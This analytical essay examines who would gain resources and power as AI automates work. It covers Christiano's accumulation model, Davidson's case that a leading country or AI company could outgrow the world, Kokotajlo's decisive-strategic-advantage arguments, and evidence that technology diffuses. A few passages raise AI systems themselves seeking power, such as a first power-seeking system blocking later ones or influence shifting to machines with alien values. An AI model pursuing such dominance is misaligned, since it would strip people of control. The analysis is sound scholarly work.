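# Control over resources in the transition to advanced AI: who gains most, and whether the outcome lasts

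## What is contested, who contests it, and what counts as gaining

Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have asked what would happen to income and power if AI did most of the work that people do now. They disagree about who would gain most, and about whether the result would last or whether rivals, voters or heirs would eventually undo it.

Resources here are the non-human inputs used to produce output and exert force, including chips, energy, minerals, land, machines, financial capital and places that nobody owns yet, such as the deep seabed and outer space. Control of a resource is the practical ability to decide how it is used, which can differ from legal ownership. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites the economist Thomas Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. But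 the mines are on South African soil, where a government could tax them heavily or take them over.

States, alone or in blocs, compete for these resources with one another, with the companies that build AI, and with other owners of capital. Within each country, rulers and citizens also compete for them. Some writers count the AI systems themselves as contenders. War is only one way to gain resources. A state can also threaten a neighbour, refuse to sell it chips, or buy its mines, while voters can tax a fortune and a ruler can confiscate one. Companies can also gain access to resources by contract. Trammell notes, for example, that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states for the oil, not the local workforce.

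Much of the argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do, but writers set the threshold differently. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper on bargaining and conflict, requires only "AI with broadly human capabilities", while Trammell considers full automation, in which a shortage of labour no longer limits production. The difference matters for wages because an AI with broadly human abilities would still leave many people in work if it had no hands or cost more to run than a worker earns.

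### Why AI would change what resources are worth

Most of the world's measured wealth is human capital, valued by what workers can expect to earn over their lives. The World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth* (2024) puts it at 60% of the total in 2020. Produced capital (factories, roads, urban land, intellectual property) made up 32%, farmland, forests and other renewable natural assets 6%, and fuels and minerals 2%. These accounts leave out the high seas and any deposit too costly to extract today, so they omit some of what states may later fight over. The human capital share is also based on future wages, so its value would shrink if machines drove wages down.

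Income similarly divides into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. Labour received 52.6% of world output in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* (2026). In the United States, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by the news site GDN Online.

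The decline that led to that record low began long before current AI systems, and weaker unions and the move of factories abroad explain some of it. Haver Analytics, a data firm, has the American share falling from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. Its figures run higher because its measure leaves some taxes out of the total. Looking at data up to the first quarter of 2026, it found that the further drop many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". One lower quarter since then isn't enough to show that it has, so the case for a large change has to rest on theory.

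The theory concerns whether machines complement workers or replace them. While production needs both, extra capital adds little without more workers to use it. In Trammell's example, a third hammer is of little use when people have only two hands. More capital then lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Trammell thinks this is why the capital share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for so long instead of rising towards 100%. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes how this could change. At first computers take only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and wages rise with computer productivity because people do the rest. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Income then depends on the assets people own, and by Trammell's count about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

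The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks the extreme case, in which capital absorbs all income, requires an implausibly strong condition. Capital's return would have to stay above depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, for ever and however much capital accumulates. A shortage of land would break that condition. Technical progress might too, because each new generation of chips cuts the value of the last and investors need compensation for the loss. This is a good objection to predictions of a labour share of zero, but a weaker one to predictions of, say, a fifth, which would still send most of the world's income to owners of capital.

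Advanced AI also changes what a country can gain by force. *AGI and War*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the example of the United States and Mexico. Most of what Mexico produces comes from Mexicans, whom an occupier would find very hard to control and whose work Americans can already buy through trade. If most of the value came instead from land, ore and machines, which don't resist occupation, a conqueror could seize most of it, though it would still have to pay for the war.

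### Christiano's model of accumulation

If income follows assets, then who owns the assets when AGI arrives could matter for a very long time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, set out the reasoning in a model that he himself calls naïve. People use the resources of one period to make those of the next, and whoever controls the first lot controls what it produces. (His "control" is a little unusual: a set of values controls a resource if the resource serves those values, whoever holds the deed.)

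If everyone reinvests everything at the same return, each owner's resources grow from R to (1 + g)R, where g is the growth rate. The world total grows by the same factor, so each owner's share stays constant. Owners who spend part of their income lose share to those who reinvest all of it. If a patient group starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows its holdings by 5% a year, while everyone else's grow by 3%, it owns half of everything after about 240 years. Some centuries later it owns nearly everything, and the shares stabilize again.

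Christiano observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on the world today. He thinks control over resources hasn't lasted because people are the most important resource and nobody can really control the next generation of them. He then goes through the obstacles to lasting control and asks how machine intelligence would affect each.

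A group can struggle to preserve its influence because it can't fully control what later generations value. If 1% of people share an outlook today, the proportion may be different among their grandchildren, whereas the owner of a machine could probably, eventually, set its values directly. Wages also limit how much owners gain. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers. If the workers were machines, the same owner would own 1% of them too and collect their earnings. Owners also die and leave their affairs to heirs and managers who want slightly different things. An AI manager could have exactly the same aims as its predecessor, and copies of it could continue the work indefinitely.

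Christiano's reply on taxation is his most speculative. He suggests that machine intelligences might win political representation, and that if 1% of them hold a given owner's values, there is no particular reason for politics to shrink that share. Bad luck doesn't change the model much either. A loss that benefits nobody just lowers the growth rate, and if a loss enriches a bystander, the bystander's position is another asset worth owning.

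Christiano finds the conclusion "plausible though very far from certain". He also worries that influence could shift a great deal before the shares freeze, perhaps to machines with values alien to people.

This conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions, that every owner earns the same return and that nobody seizes anyone else's property. Trammell doubts the first, because large investors can get into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small ones. In that case, owners' relative shares diverge instead of staying constant. On the second, Christiano's answer on taxation deals with legislatures and largely doesn't apply to seizure by an army, and *AGI and War* gives a reason to expect armies to become more interested in seizing property.

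### Three meanings of gaining

Gaining can mean having a higher income, a larger share of world output, or more power to coerce others and resist their coercion. A party can gain in one of these senses while losing in another. In the following invented example, AI multiplies world output by a hundred, and each party spends 5% of its output on armed forces.

| | Output before | Output after | Share before | Share after | Military spending before | Military spending after |
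|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 200 | 20% | 2% | 1 | 10 |
| Country B | 30 | 6,000 | 30% | 60% | 1.5 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 3,800 | 50% | 38% | 2.5 | 190 |

Country A is ten times richer, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen from 20% to 2%. Country B used to outspend it on arms by three to two and now outspends it by thirty to one. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University publication, describes a similar scenario, in which most societies without AI "benefit indirectly and continue to fall behind".

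Whether A should be pleased depends on what it wants. The tenfold income matters for medicine, housing and travel, but A's share matters for things whose supply does not grow, such as Trammell's example of the world's most beautiful beach, because richer buyers bid up the price. Trammell also distinguishes investors' absolute future budget from their place in the distribution. He advises investors outside the very top who care about their place to take unusual risks, because they are likely to go bust but have no hope of catching up by being cautious. A government that cares about its share of the world in the same way also has a motive to gamble.

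A country's power to coerce others depends only loosely on its economic output. In the model of empire-building in *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017), conquest depends on resources, the technology and costs of war, alliances, and who borders whom. Trammell argues that power comes from being either necessary for production or "sufficient for destruction". A country with 2% of world output might therefore hold off another with nuclear weapons, or by controlling a mineral the other cannot do without.

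A's row also doesn't show who inside the country receives the 200. If a ruler kept 190, the citizens would share the remaining 10. They used to share most of the 20, so they would be poorer even though the country had become ten times richer.

### Stable, fair, or merely unchanged

A division of resources is stable when no group able to overturn it would gain by doing so, once that group accounts for the later consequences. For example, two of three powers might profit today from dividing the third's resources between them, but the weaker of the two might still refuse because it would be the next target.

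Whether a division of resources is fair is a separate question from whether it lasts. Trammell imagines a fully automated economy in which everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. Income inequality would stop rising, at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person receives everything; the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.) The shares would hold steady, but few people would call them fair. They hold steady only because of the assumptions. Most of the population would gain from a new division, so this one is stable in the strict sense only if they can't force a change or would lose more than they won by trying. A perfectly fair division can also be unstable. For example, two equal rivals who split a territory equally may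 each have reason to strike first if surprise decides the war.

A division of resources can last without being stable. A border may stand for decades because the neighbour has not finished arming, or has not noticed that it could win. Whether the division is stable depends on who could upset it and what they would have left afterwards. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which a state of affairs, once reached, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. A division can be stable this decade without being locked in, since a new weapon or a newly opened territory can change who is able to overturn it.

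### Four views of who gains most

One view is that the leading country or company ends up with almost everything, perhaps through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A second is that early leads fade as others buy, copy, steal or reinvent the technology, so most of the benefit goes to the world at large. A third is that the owners of scarce inputs do best, because they can charge everyone else for chips, energy or minerals that nobody can soon replace or produce in greater quantity. A fourth is that rulers and owners gain at the expense of citizens. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour weakens society's incentives to care about people and entrenches those who already hold power.

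## The case that the leader in AI ends up with almost everything

In 2014, Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a lead big enough for world domination. A state, a company or an AI system could hold one, and the holder doesn't have to use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a group able to take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try.

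People usually imagine the leader gaining such an advantage through weapons, or through an AI that improves itself faster than anyone can respond. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one AI system would come to dominate the rest, starts from the idea that the first power-seeking system would stop later ones from gaining comparable power if it grew quickly enough before they arrived.

The most explicit case that the leader in AI would take nearly everything is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought. Davidson argues that a country that led in AI might grow until it produced more than 99% of world output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent this.

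### How a lead could compound

A shortage of workers limits the value of extra machines, but AGI and capable robots would remove that limit. A country could invest its output in chips and robots that do the work, then reinvest what they produce in more of them.

This loop alone would make growth fast, but growth wouldn't keep speeding up. A country that doubles both its machines and its machine workers gets roughly double the output. It can then build twice as much as before, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. For growth to accelerate, the machines also have to become more productive. Davidson combines the new loop with those that economies already have, such as research. A larger economy can support more researchers, whose discoveries raise what each machine produces.

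Something similar may have happened with people. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. Modern economies have lost that link because richer countries don't produce proportionately more workers. Davidson is in effect claiming that AGI would restore it.

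Recent growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every thirty years, and equal growth rates leave countries' relative sizes unchanged, as in Christiano's model. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth by much. If it does, though, size itself becomes an advantage. For a closed economy, one that neither trades nor shares technology, he uses the equation

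Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The equation solves dY/dt = kY², which means that the growth rate at any moment is kY. An economy twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. The denominator falls to zero when t = 1/(kY₀), and output becomes infinite. This blow-up date comes sooner for the larger economy.

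If the leader and the follower are closed economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is set so that they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year, the leader reaches its blow-up date in 33.3 years and the follower in 50.

| Share of the way to the leader's blow-up date | Years from the start | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
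| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 50% | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 30% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 33.2 | 12,000 | 119 | about 100 | 600% | 5.9% |

Most of the gap opens at the very end. After thirty years the leader produces six times as much as the follower, and about three years later it produces a hundred times as much.

The follower reaches an output of 60, where the leader began, after 16.7 years. It stays 16.7 years behind, but as growth speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap in output. Davidson gives a similar example. A country whose output is 50% larger than a rival's is about fourteen years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, the fourteen-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

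How far the leader pulls ahead depends heavily on the choice of equation. In Ord's general form, the rate of change of a growing quantity A is proportional to A^r, and Davidson's equation is the case r = 2. Any r above 1 gives accelerating growth, but with r = 1.1 the larger economy in the example would at first grow only 4% faster than the smaller one (3% a year against about 2.9%). By the time the leader had grown a thousandfold, the ratio between them would have risen from 1.5 to 2.2, compared with about 500 under Davidson's equation. Accelerating growth therefore puts the leader far ahead only if it responds strongly to size or continues through an enormous expansion.

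### What would end the acceleration

No economy can produce an infinite amount, and a curve of this kind can fit the past well without predicting the future. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that this date is now about a month away and world population is still finite.

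Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Researchers expect the model to fail before then, because there may be an upper limit to what technology can do and because each trip round the feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the first trip took half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, infinitely many trips would fit into one year. But if no trip can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and output stays finite however much each trip adds. Ord is writing about AI that improves AI, but the same arithmetic applies to factories that build factories.

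How short the loop could become is uncertain. Davidson thinks machines could plausibly double in weeks at the limits of technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates more cautiously in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. His estimate uses official input-output tables, which record the goods each industry needs from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that, with human labour automated, those tables give the speed at which the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

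The leader's prospects depend on which kind of limit growth reaches first. If there is a maximum speed of growth, both countries in Davidson's example end up doubling every two years, and the leader stays 128 times larger for as long as that continues. If there is a maximum size instead, the leader reaches it and stops, and the follower catches up fourteen years later. If growth falls back to 3% a year, a fourteen-year lead again makes the leader about 1.5 times larger.

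Davidson accepts that a country which reaches the limits of technology would eventually lose its lead, unless it had claimed something others couldn't copy while it was ahead, such as most of the solar system's energy.

### Why the leader needs half the world

Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc and traded without the United States, Davidson expects that they would outgrow it.

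Under the same equation, the outcome depends heavily on whether the rest of the world is united. If the United States starts with an output of 25 and a united rest of the world starts with 75, the American share of world output falls below 5% by the time the bloc is 90% of the way to its blow-up date. If the other 75 is instead split among five closed economies of 15 each, the United States has about 60% of world output by the time it is 90% of the way to its own blow-up date.

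Davidson also considers whether the United States could gain a majority of world output by striking separate deals with members of the bloc. He is sceptical, because its fallback without a deal would be a shrinking share. The obvious fair deal would keep everyone's share constant, and the United States hasn't gained most of the world's output through a century of trade.

A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output for separation to be viable. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies have 50.5%: 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. Without Australia, the bloc would have 49%.

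A majority that thin guarantees dominance only if growth continues all the way to infinity. With the same k as in the earlier example, a bloc with 50.5% would be about ten months ahead of a united rest of the world. At 90% of the way to its blow-up date, it would still produce only about 55% of world output. The bloc would do better if the other countries didn't trade with each other, or if it had AGI first and the others had to wait.

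### Could the United States reach 70%?

Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could give the United States alone more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce about 72% of the total. The same calculation for China, which starts at 1 to 4, gives two thirds.

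Britain's record is weak support for a figure that high. Its rise took four centuries and began long before the Industrial Revolution. According to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*, British output per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, which multiplied it by only about 2.3. The rest of Britain's gain in share has to come from other years, population growth or slow growth elsewhere. A 2.3-fold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to 43%. To reach half, the United States would need a threefold gain and China a fourfold one.

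The starting point is also uncertain. Estimates of output in 1500 rely heavily on reconstructions by the economist Angus Maddison, and Silicon Canals reports that the economic historian Gregory Clark challenged the assumptions behind Maddison's pre-1820 figures. A modest error in a share as small as 1% changes the multiple a lot. If Britain had 2% in 1500, its share rose fourfold, and the equivalent American figure is 57%.

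The United States could still reach 70%. AGI might spread less easily than steam engines did, or affect far more of the economy at once. But then the estimate depends on those claims about AI, and Britain's example adds little support for them. It's also not obvious that the first country to reach AGI would gain the most. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state that lost the race to AGI could still be the first to build the machines.

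### What separation would cost

An economy with more than half of world output would still depend on other economies, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson's example is the semiconductor supply chain. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, has learned over decades.

He answers that a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden break cut output everywhere to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained and would still be on course to outgrow the others. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. If weekly doubling ever proved possible, recovery would take eleven days. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of separation to get a deal. Since both sides would lose from a break,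 the others might agree to terms that kept trade going and left the leader free to outgrow them.

This works if the break hurts everyone about equally, and there's no particular reason it should. If the leader produces 60 units and everyone else combined produces 40, a break that cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to half leaves each side with 20, and the leader loses its majority. A country that leads in software but buys its chips, metals and machine tools abroad could be in this position.

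Davidson isn't convinced by the self-sufficiency objection and thinks the growth argument is strong, especially for a bloc. He is much less sure that a leader could stop others from copying its technology, which he thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. In his view, this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

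### Could a single company do it?

A company has one advantage over a country, which is that it can more easily refuse deals that help its rivals. Davidson nevertheless thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

The leader would first need a monopoly on the best AI. A company might be the first to automate its own research, then use its temporary lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage competitors. Since AI would by then do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour. But it would still need factories and robots to produce anything physical. To outgrow everyone else, it would have to own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up with its AI.

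Davidson puts that capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build it. He supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of self-replicating machines nine months before its monopoly ends. If the machines double every month, the company will have $512 trillion of them by then.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion of machines after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. The stock of machines needn't double every month from the start, though. If building speed doubled with every three doublings of the stock, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough to pass $400 trillion in nine months.

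Davidson originally thought this was unlikely. He expected the number of machines to take about a year to double just after AGI, and he thought a government would have strong national security reasons to stop a company acquiring so much industrial power. He also doubted that existing firms would cooperate cheaply. ASML, for example, could demand a large part of the profits because it could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead.

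He later decided that his starting point was too early, and now thinks the right one is the end of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that each advance speeds up the next, even without more chips. The condition for this, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is that doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that this condition holds, though it may not. The process would eventually slow as it ran into other constraints.

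By then the company would have much better AI than when AGI arrived, and would have had longer to experiment with robots. After building a simple model, Davidson thought the most plausible version involved a lead of about six months, starting with $250 billion of machines that doubled in about a month and then faster. Even this version is demanding, because growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one every seventeen days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though he found the idea more plausible than before.

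### Kokotajlo's case for a lead of months

Kokotajlo thinks much less might be enough. He first argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), claiming that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships arrived. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be worth as much. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

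He later called a central part of the argument wrong, explaining in the *Review* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in years. When everyone's research speeds up equally, the front-runner discovers more ideas that its rivals lack, but it is no further ahead in time. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research that rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start might keep its lead.

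In his reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo went further, writing that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered the intelligence explosion years ahead, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it. If progress ran at a hundred times the normal pace, the leader would make fifty years of ordinary progress in six months. By the time engineers elsewhere had taken apart one of the leader's products and learned to make it, it might already be obsolete.

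Davidson answered that other countries would have capable AI of their own, or could buy it, so their copying would speed up too. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would be far too weak to keep up. Davidson largely accepted this for a very fast software explosion, and estimated that the leader's advantage might then be like having a thousand times more researchers who each think four times faster. But he expected followers to get nearly equal AI once software progress slowed, perhaps with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expected the factory building to overlap with the software progress, so the leader would already own most of the useful machines by then.

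The speed at which machines can multiply therefore matters at least as much as the speed at which AI improves. The table shows the advantage a six-month lead gives over a follower on the same path.

| Time for output to double | Doublings in six months | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Three months | 2 | 4 |
| One month | 6 | 64 |
| One week | 26 | 67 million |

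At Binder's rate, a six-month lead is useful but far from decisive. A small country needs even faster growth to make up for its size. If it started with 1% of the world's machines and doubled them every month for six months while no other country added any, it would have 64 machines for every 99 elsewhere.

Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could get around some of the practical obstacles by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson thought replacing ASML would still take many months, because its factories were built up from years of its suppliers' output.

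Kokotajlo also drops the peaceful part of Davidson's argument. He says the small country would at some point have to use its economic lead to conquer other countries or claim resources in space, or the rest of the world would eventually catch up. He thinks conquest would be possible because a lead in industry would also be a lead in weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a similar idea in their podcast, that an economy twice the size of its rival's might have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

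Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that this overlooks nuclear weapons. The American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. He thinks a country could produce nearly all the world's output and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, unless it could also disable its rivals' arsenals or survive their use.

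## The case that early leads fade and gains spread

In his Forethought essay, Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that the leader has to discover each new technology, while everyone else can copy it.

People who expect early leads to fade argue that knowledge is much harder to keep than gold or territory, because any number of factories can use the same design. They expect the country that first builds advanced AI to do well for some years, until its rivals get something similar. In their view, most of the benefit ends up with the people who use the technology, wherever they live.

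### How a technology leaves the country that developed it

Sales are the most ordinary way for AI technology to spread, because AI companies want foreign customers and customers can learn from what they buy. If a company sells access to a model over the internet, a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Buyers of chips, phones or robots can take them apart, and Davidson thinks it unrealistic to prevent another country from getting any copies.

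Published results also help rivals. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how performance improved with more computing per answer. Davidson believes the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek later built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

Spies and hackers can take what a company doesn't sell or publish. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American one. Skilled workers can also take knowledge with them when they leave. Britain banned its textile artisans from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island. And secrecy can't prevent independent discovery. Mathematicians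 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but researchers at Stanford published the same idea in 1976.

A government could restrict some of these channels. In the United States, companies compete with one another to sell abroad, so the government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks the country isn't coordinated enough to do this by default, and that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies. He can imagine it happening as part of an allied effort against authoritarian countries, or if a small group that wanted to dominate the world seized power in a coup.

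### Why followers can grow faster than leaders

A country far behind the leader can grow quickly by installing technology that already exists. It doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments that went into developing that technology, and because it has few machines per worker, each extra machine adds a lot to output. Its growth slows as it gets closer to the leader and has less left to copy.

Maddison's estimates for 1950 put output per head in Japan at about 20% of the American level, in South Korea at 9% and in China at 5%. By 2022, on the inflation-adjusted figures that Forethought charts, output per head was about $52,000 in the United States, about $47,000 in both Japan and South Korea, and $19,000 in China, or 37% of the American level. Those figures probably overstate how far Japan and South Korea have caught up, because World Bank comparisons that adjust for local prices put both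 nearer two thirds of the American level. Even at two thirds, South Korea's output per head has risen more than sevenfold relative to America's.

Much of what these countries installed came from abroad. The company that became Sony, for example, licensed the transistor from the American firm Western Electric in the early 1950s. The technology was also open to other poor countries, but most didn't catch up. India is at about $7,000 on the same chart.

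### Ding on invention and use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country pulls ahead in an industrial revolution when its institutions spread general-purpose technologies more widely than its rivals' do. These technologies, such as electricity and computing, are useful in almost every industry, but they raise a country's productivity only once thousands of ordinary firms use them, which takes decades. Ding therefore doubts that being first to invent was what mattered in past industrial revolutions. He also disputes the common account that a great power rises by dominating the most advanced new industries and collecting the profits.

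His account of the Second Industrial Revolution, roughly 1870 to 1914, shows the difference. Synthetic dyes were one of the most advanced industries of the time, and Germany had the best chemists and made most of the world's supply. But dominating new industries was not enough to make Germany the most productive economy. The United States overtook Britain instead and stayed ahead.

Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal parts. British workshops had pioneered many of them. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts in bulk, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and mechanics carried the methods from one trade to the next. The Morrill Act of 1862 had given states land to fund colleges that taught practical subjects. These colleges trained many competent mechanical engineers, though few of them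 were distinguished scientists. Engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, which made it easier for one firm to use another's products. Germany profited from its lead in dyes, but better dyes didn't help firms in unrelated industries, such as plough makers.

Ding's other cases are Britain in the First Industrial Revolution and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japanese firms took much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers across more of the economy.

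Ding bases his theory on only three industrial revolutions, although he adds statistical evidence. The theory also explains which great power takes the lead, and one country could do so without the rest of the world gaining much. It doesn't even favour a challenger in AI, since Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to train the workforce that AI needs.

The bottleneck he describes, a shortage of skilled people, might also disappear after AGI. If AI can do a mechanical engineer's job, a country with few engineers can rent as much AI labor as it can afford. Diffusion would then be faster, but the advantage might pass from countries with good colleges to those with machines and cheap power.

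### Why adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slower process of people and firms learning to use them. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are two years old, and models have improved greatly since then, but the argument is about the firms that use AI, which have changed much more slowly.

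Their main historical example is electricity. The economist Paul David found that its benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who only replaced steam power with electric motors gained little. The gains came when owners redesigned factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

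Some delays come from the need to learn safely. AlphaZero, an AI system, learned chess in hours because it could rapidly play against itself and improve. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but they took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. AI may also have to learn separately in each organisation, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

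Slow adoption limits the leader as well as its followers. If American firms need twenty years to reorganise around AI, a lead of a year or two in the best models gives them little time to raise output before rivals catch up. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan still expected slow effects on the labour market, but wrote that adversaries, especially states, could match the most advanced AI "within months". They see no physical bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon, and think controls on chip exports do much less to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading than to preserve a lead in innovation.

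This argument is persuasive about the next decade or so, which is roughly the period it is meant to cover. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the subject as the "medium-term future of AI", and the original essay leaves open what comes afterwards. Electrification was slow because managers and workers had to change how they did things. A new factory run entirely by robots would avoid this delay, although it would still need planning permission and a connection to the power grid.

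### How little of the value innovators keep

Even a company that stays ahead may keep little of the value it creates. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of their innovations US innovators outside farming kept between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on capital, because investors could have earned that return elsewhere.

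Nordhaus treats an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. At first the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit and passes the rest to customers through lower prices. Competitors then imitate the innovation, and the innovator's share shrinks. From data on productivity and profits, Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the saving and that this share fell by about 20% a year. At that rate, an innovator would keep about 2.3% after five years. Over the whole life of an innovation, with later years discounted, innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

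The figure is an average across an economy in which most innovators had competitors. A company with a monopoly on AGI could keep far more. Nordhaus studied only the United States, so many of the consumers who gained were American too. His estimate is good evidence that value leaves the innovating firm, but it doesn't measure how much leaves the country.

### American AI in German factories

Davidson offers a reason to expect the gains to cross borders. Suppose American companies have AI that can do the thinking of any engineer. To build robots, they would also need factories, machine tools, raw materials and, at first, human labor, and most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. A German manufacturer could hire American AI to show its workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. Both companies would gain. The robots would be in Germany, where they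 would build the next generation of robots, so the new industry would stay spread around the world as it grew.

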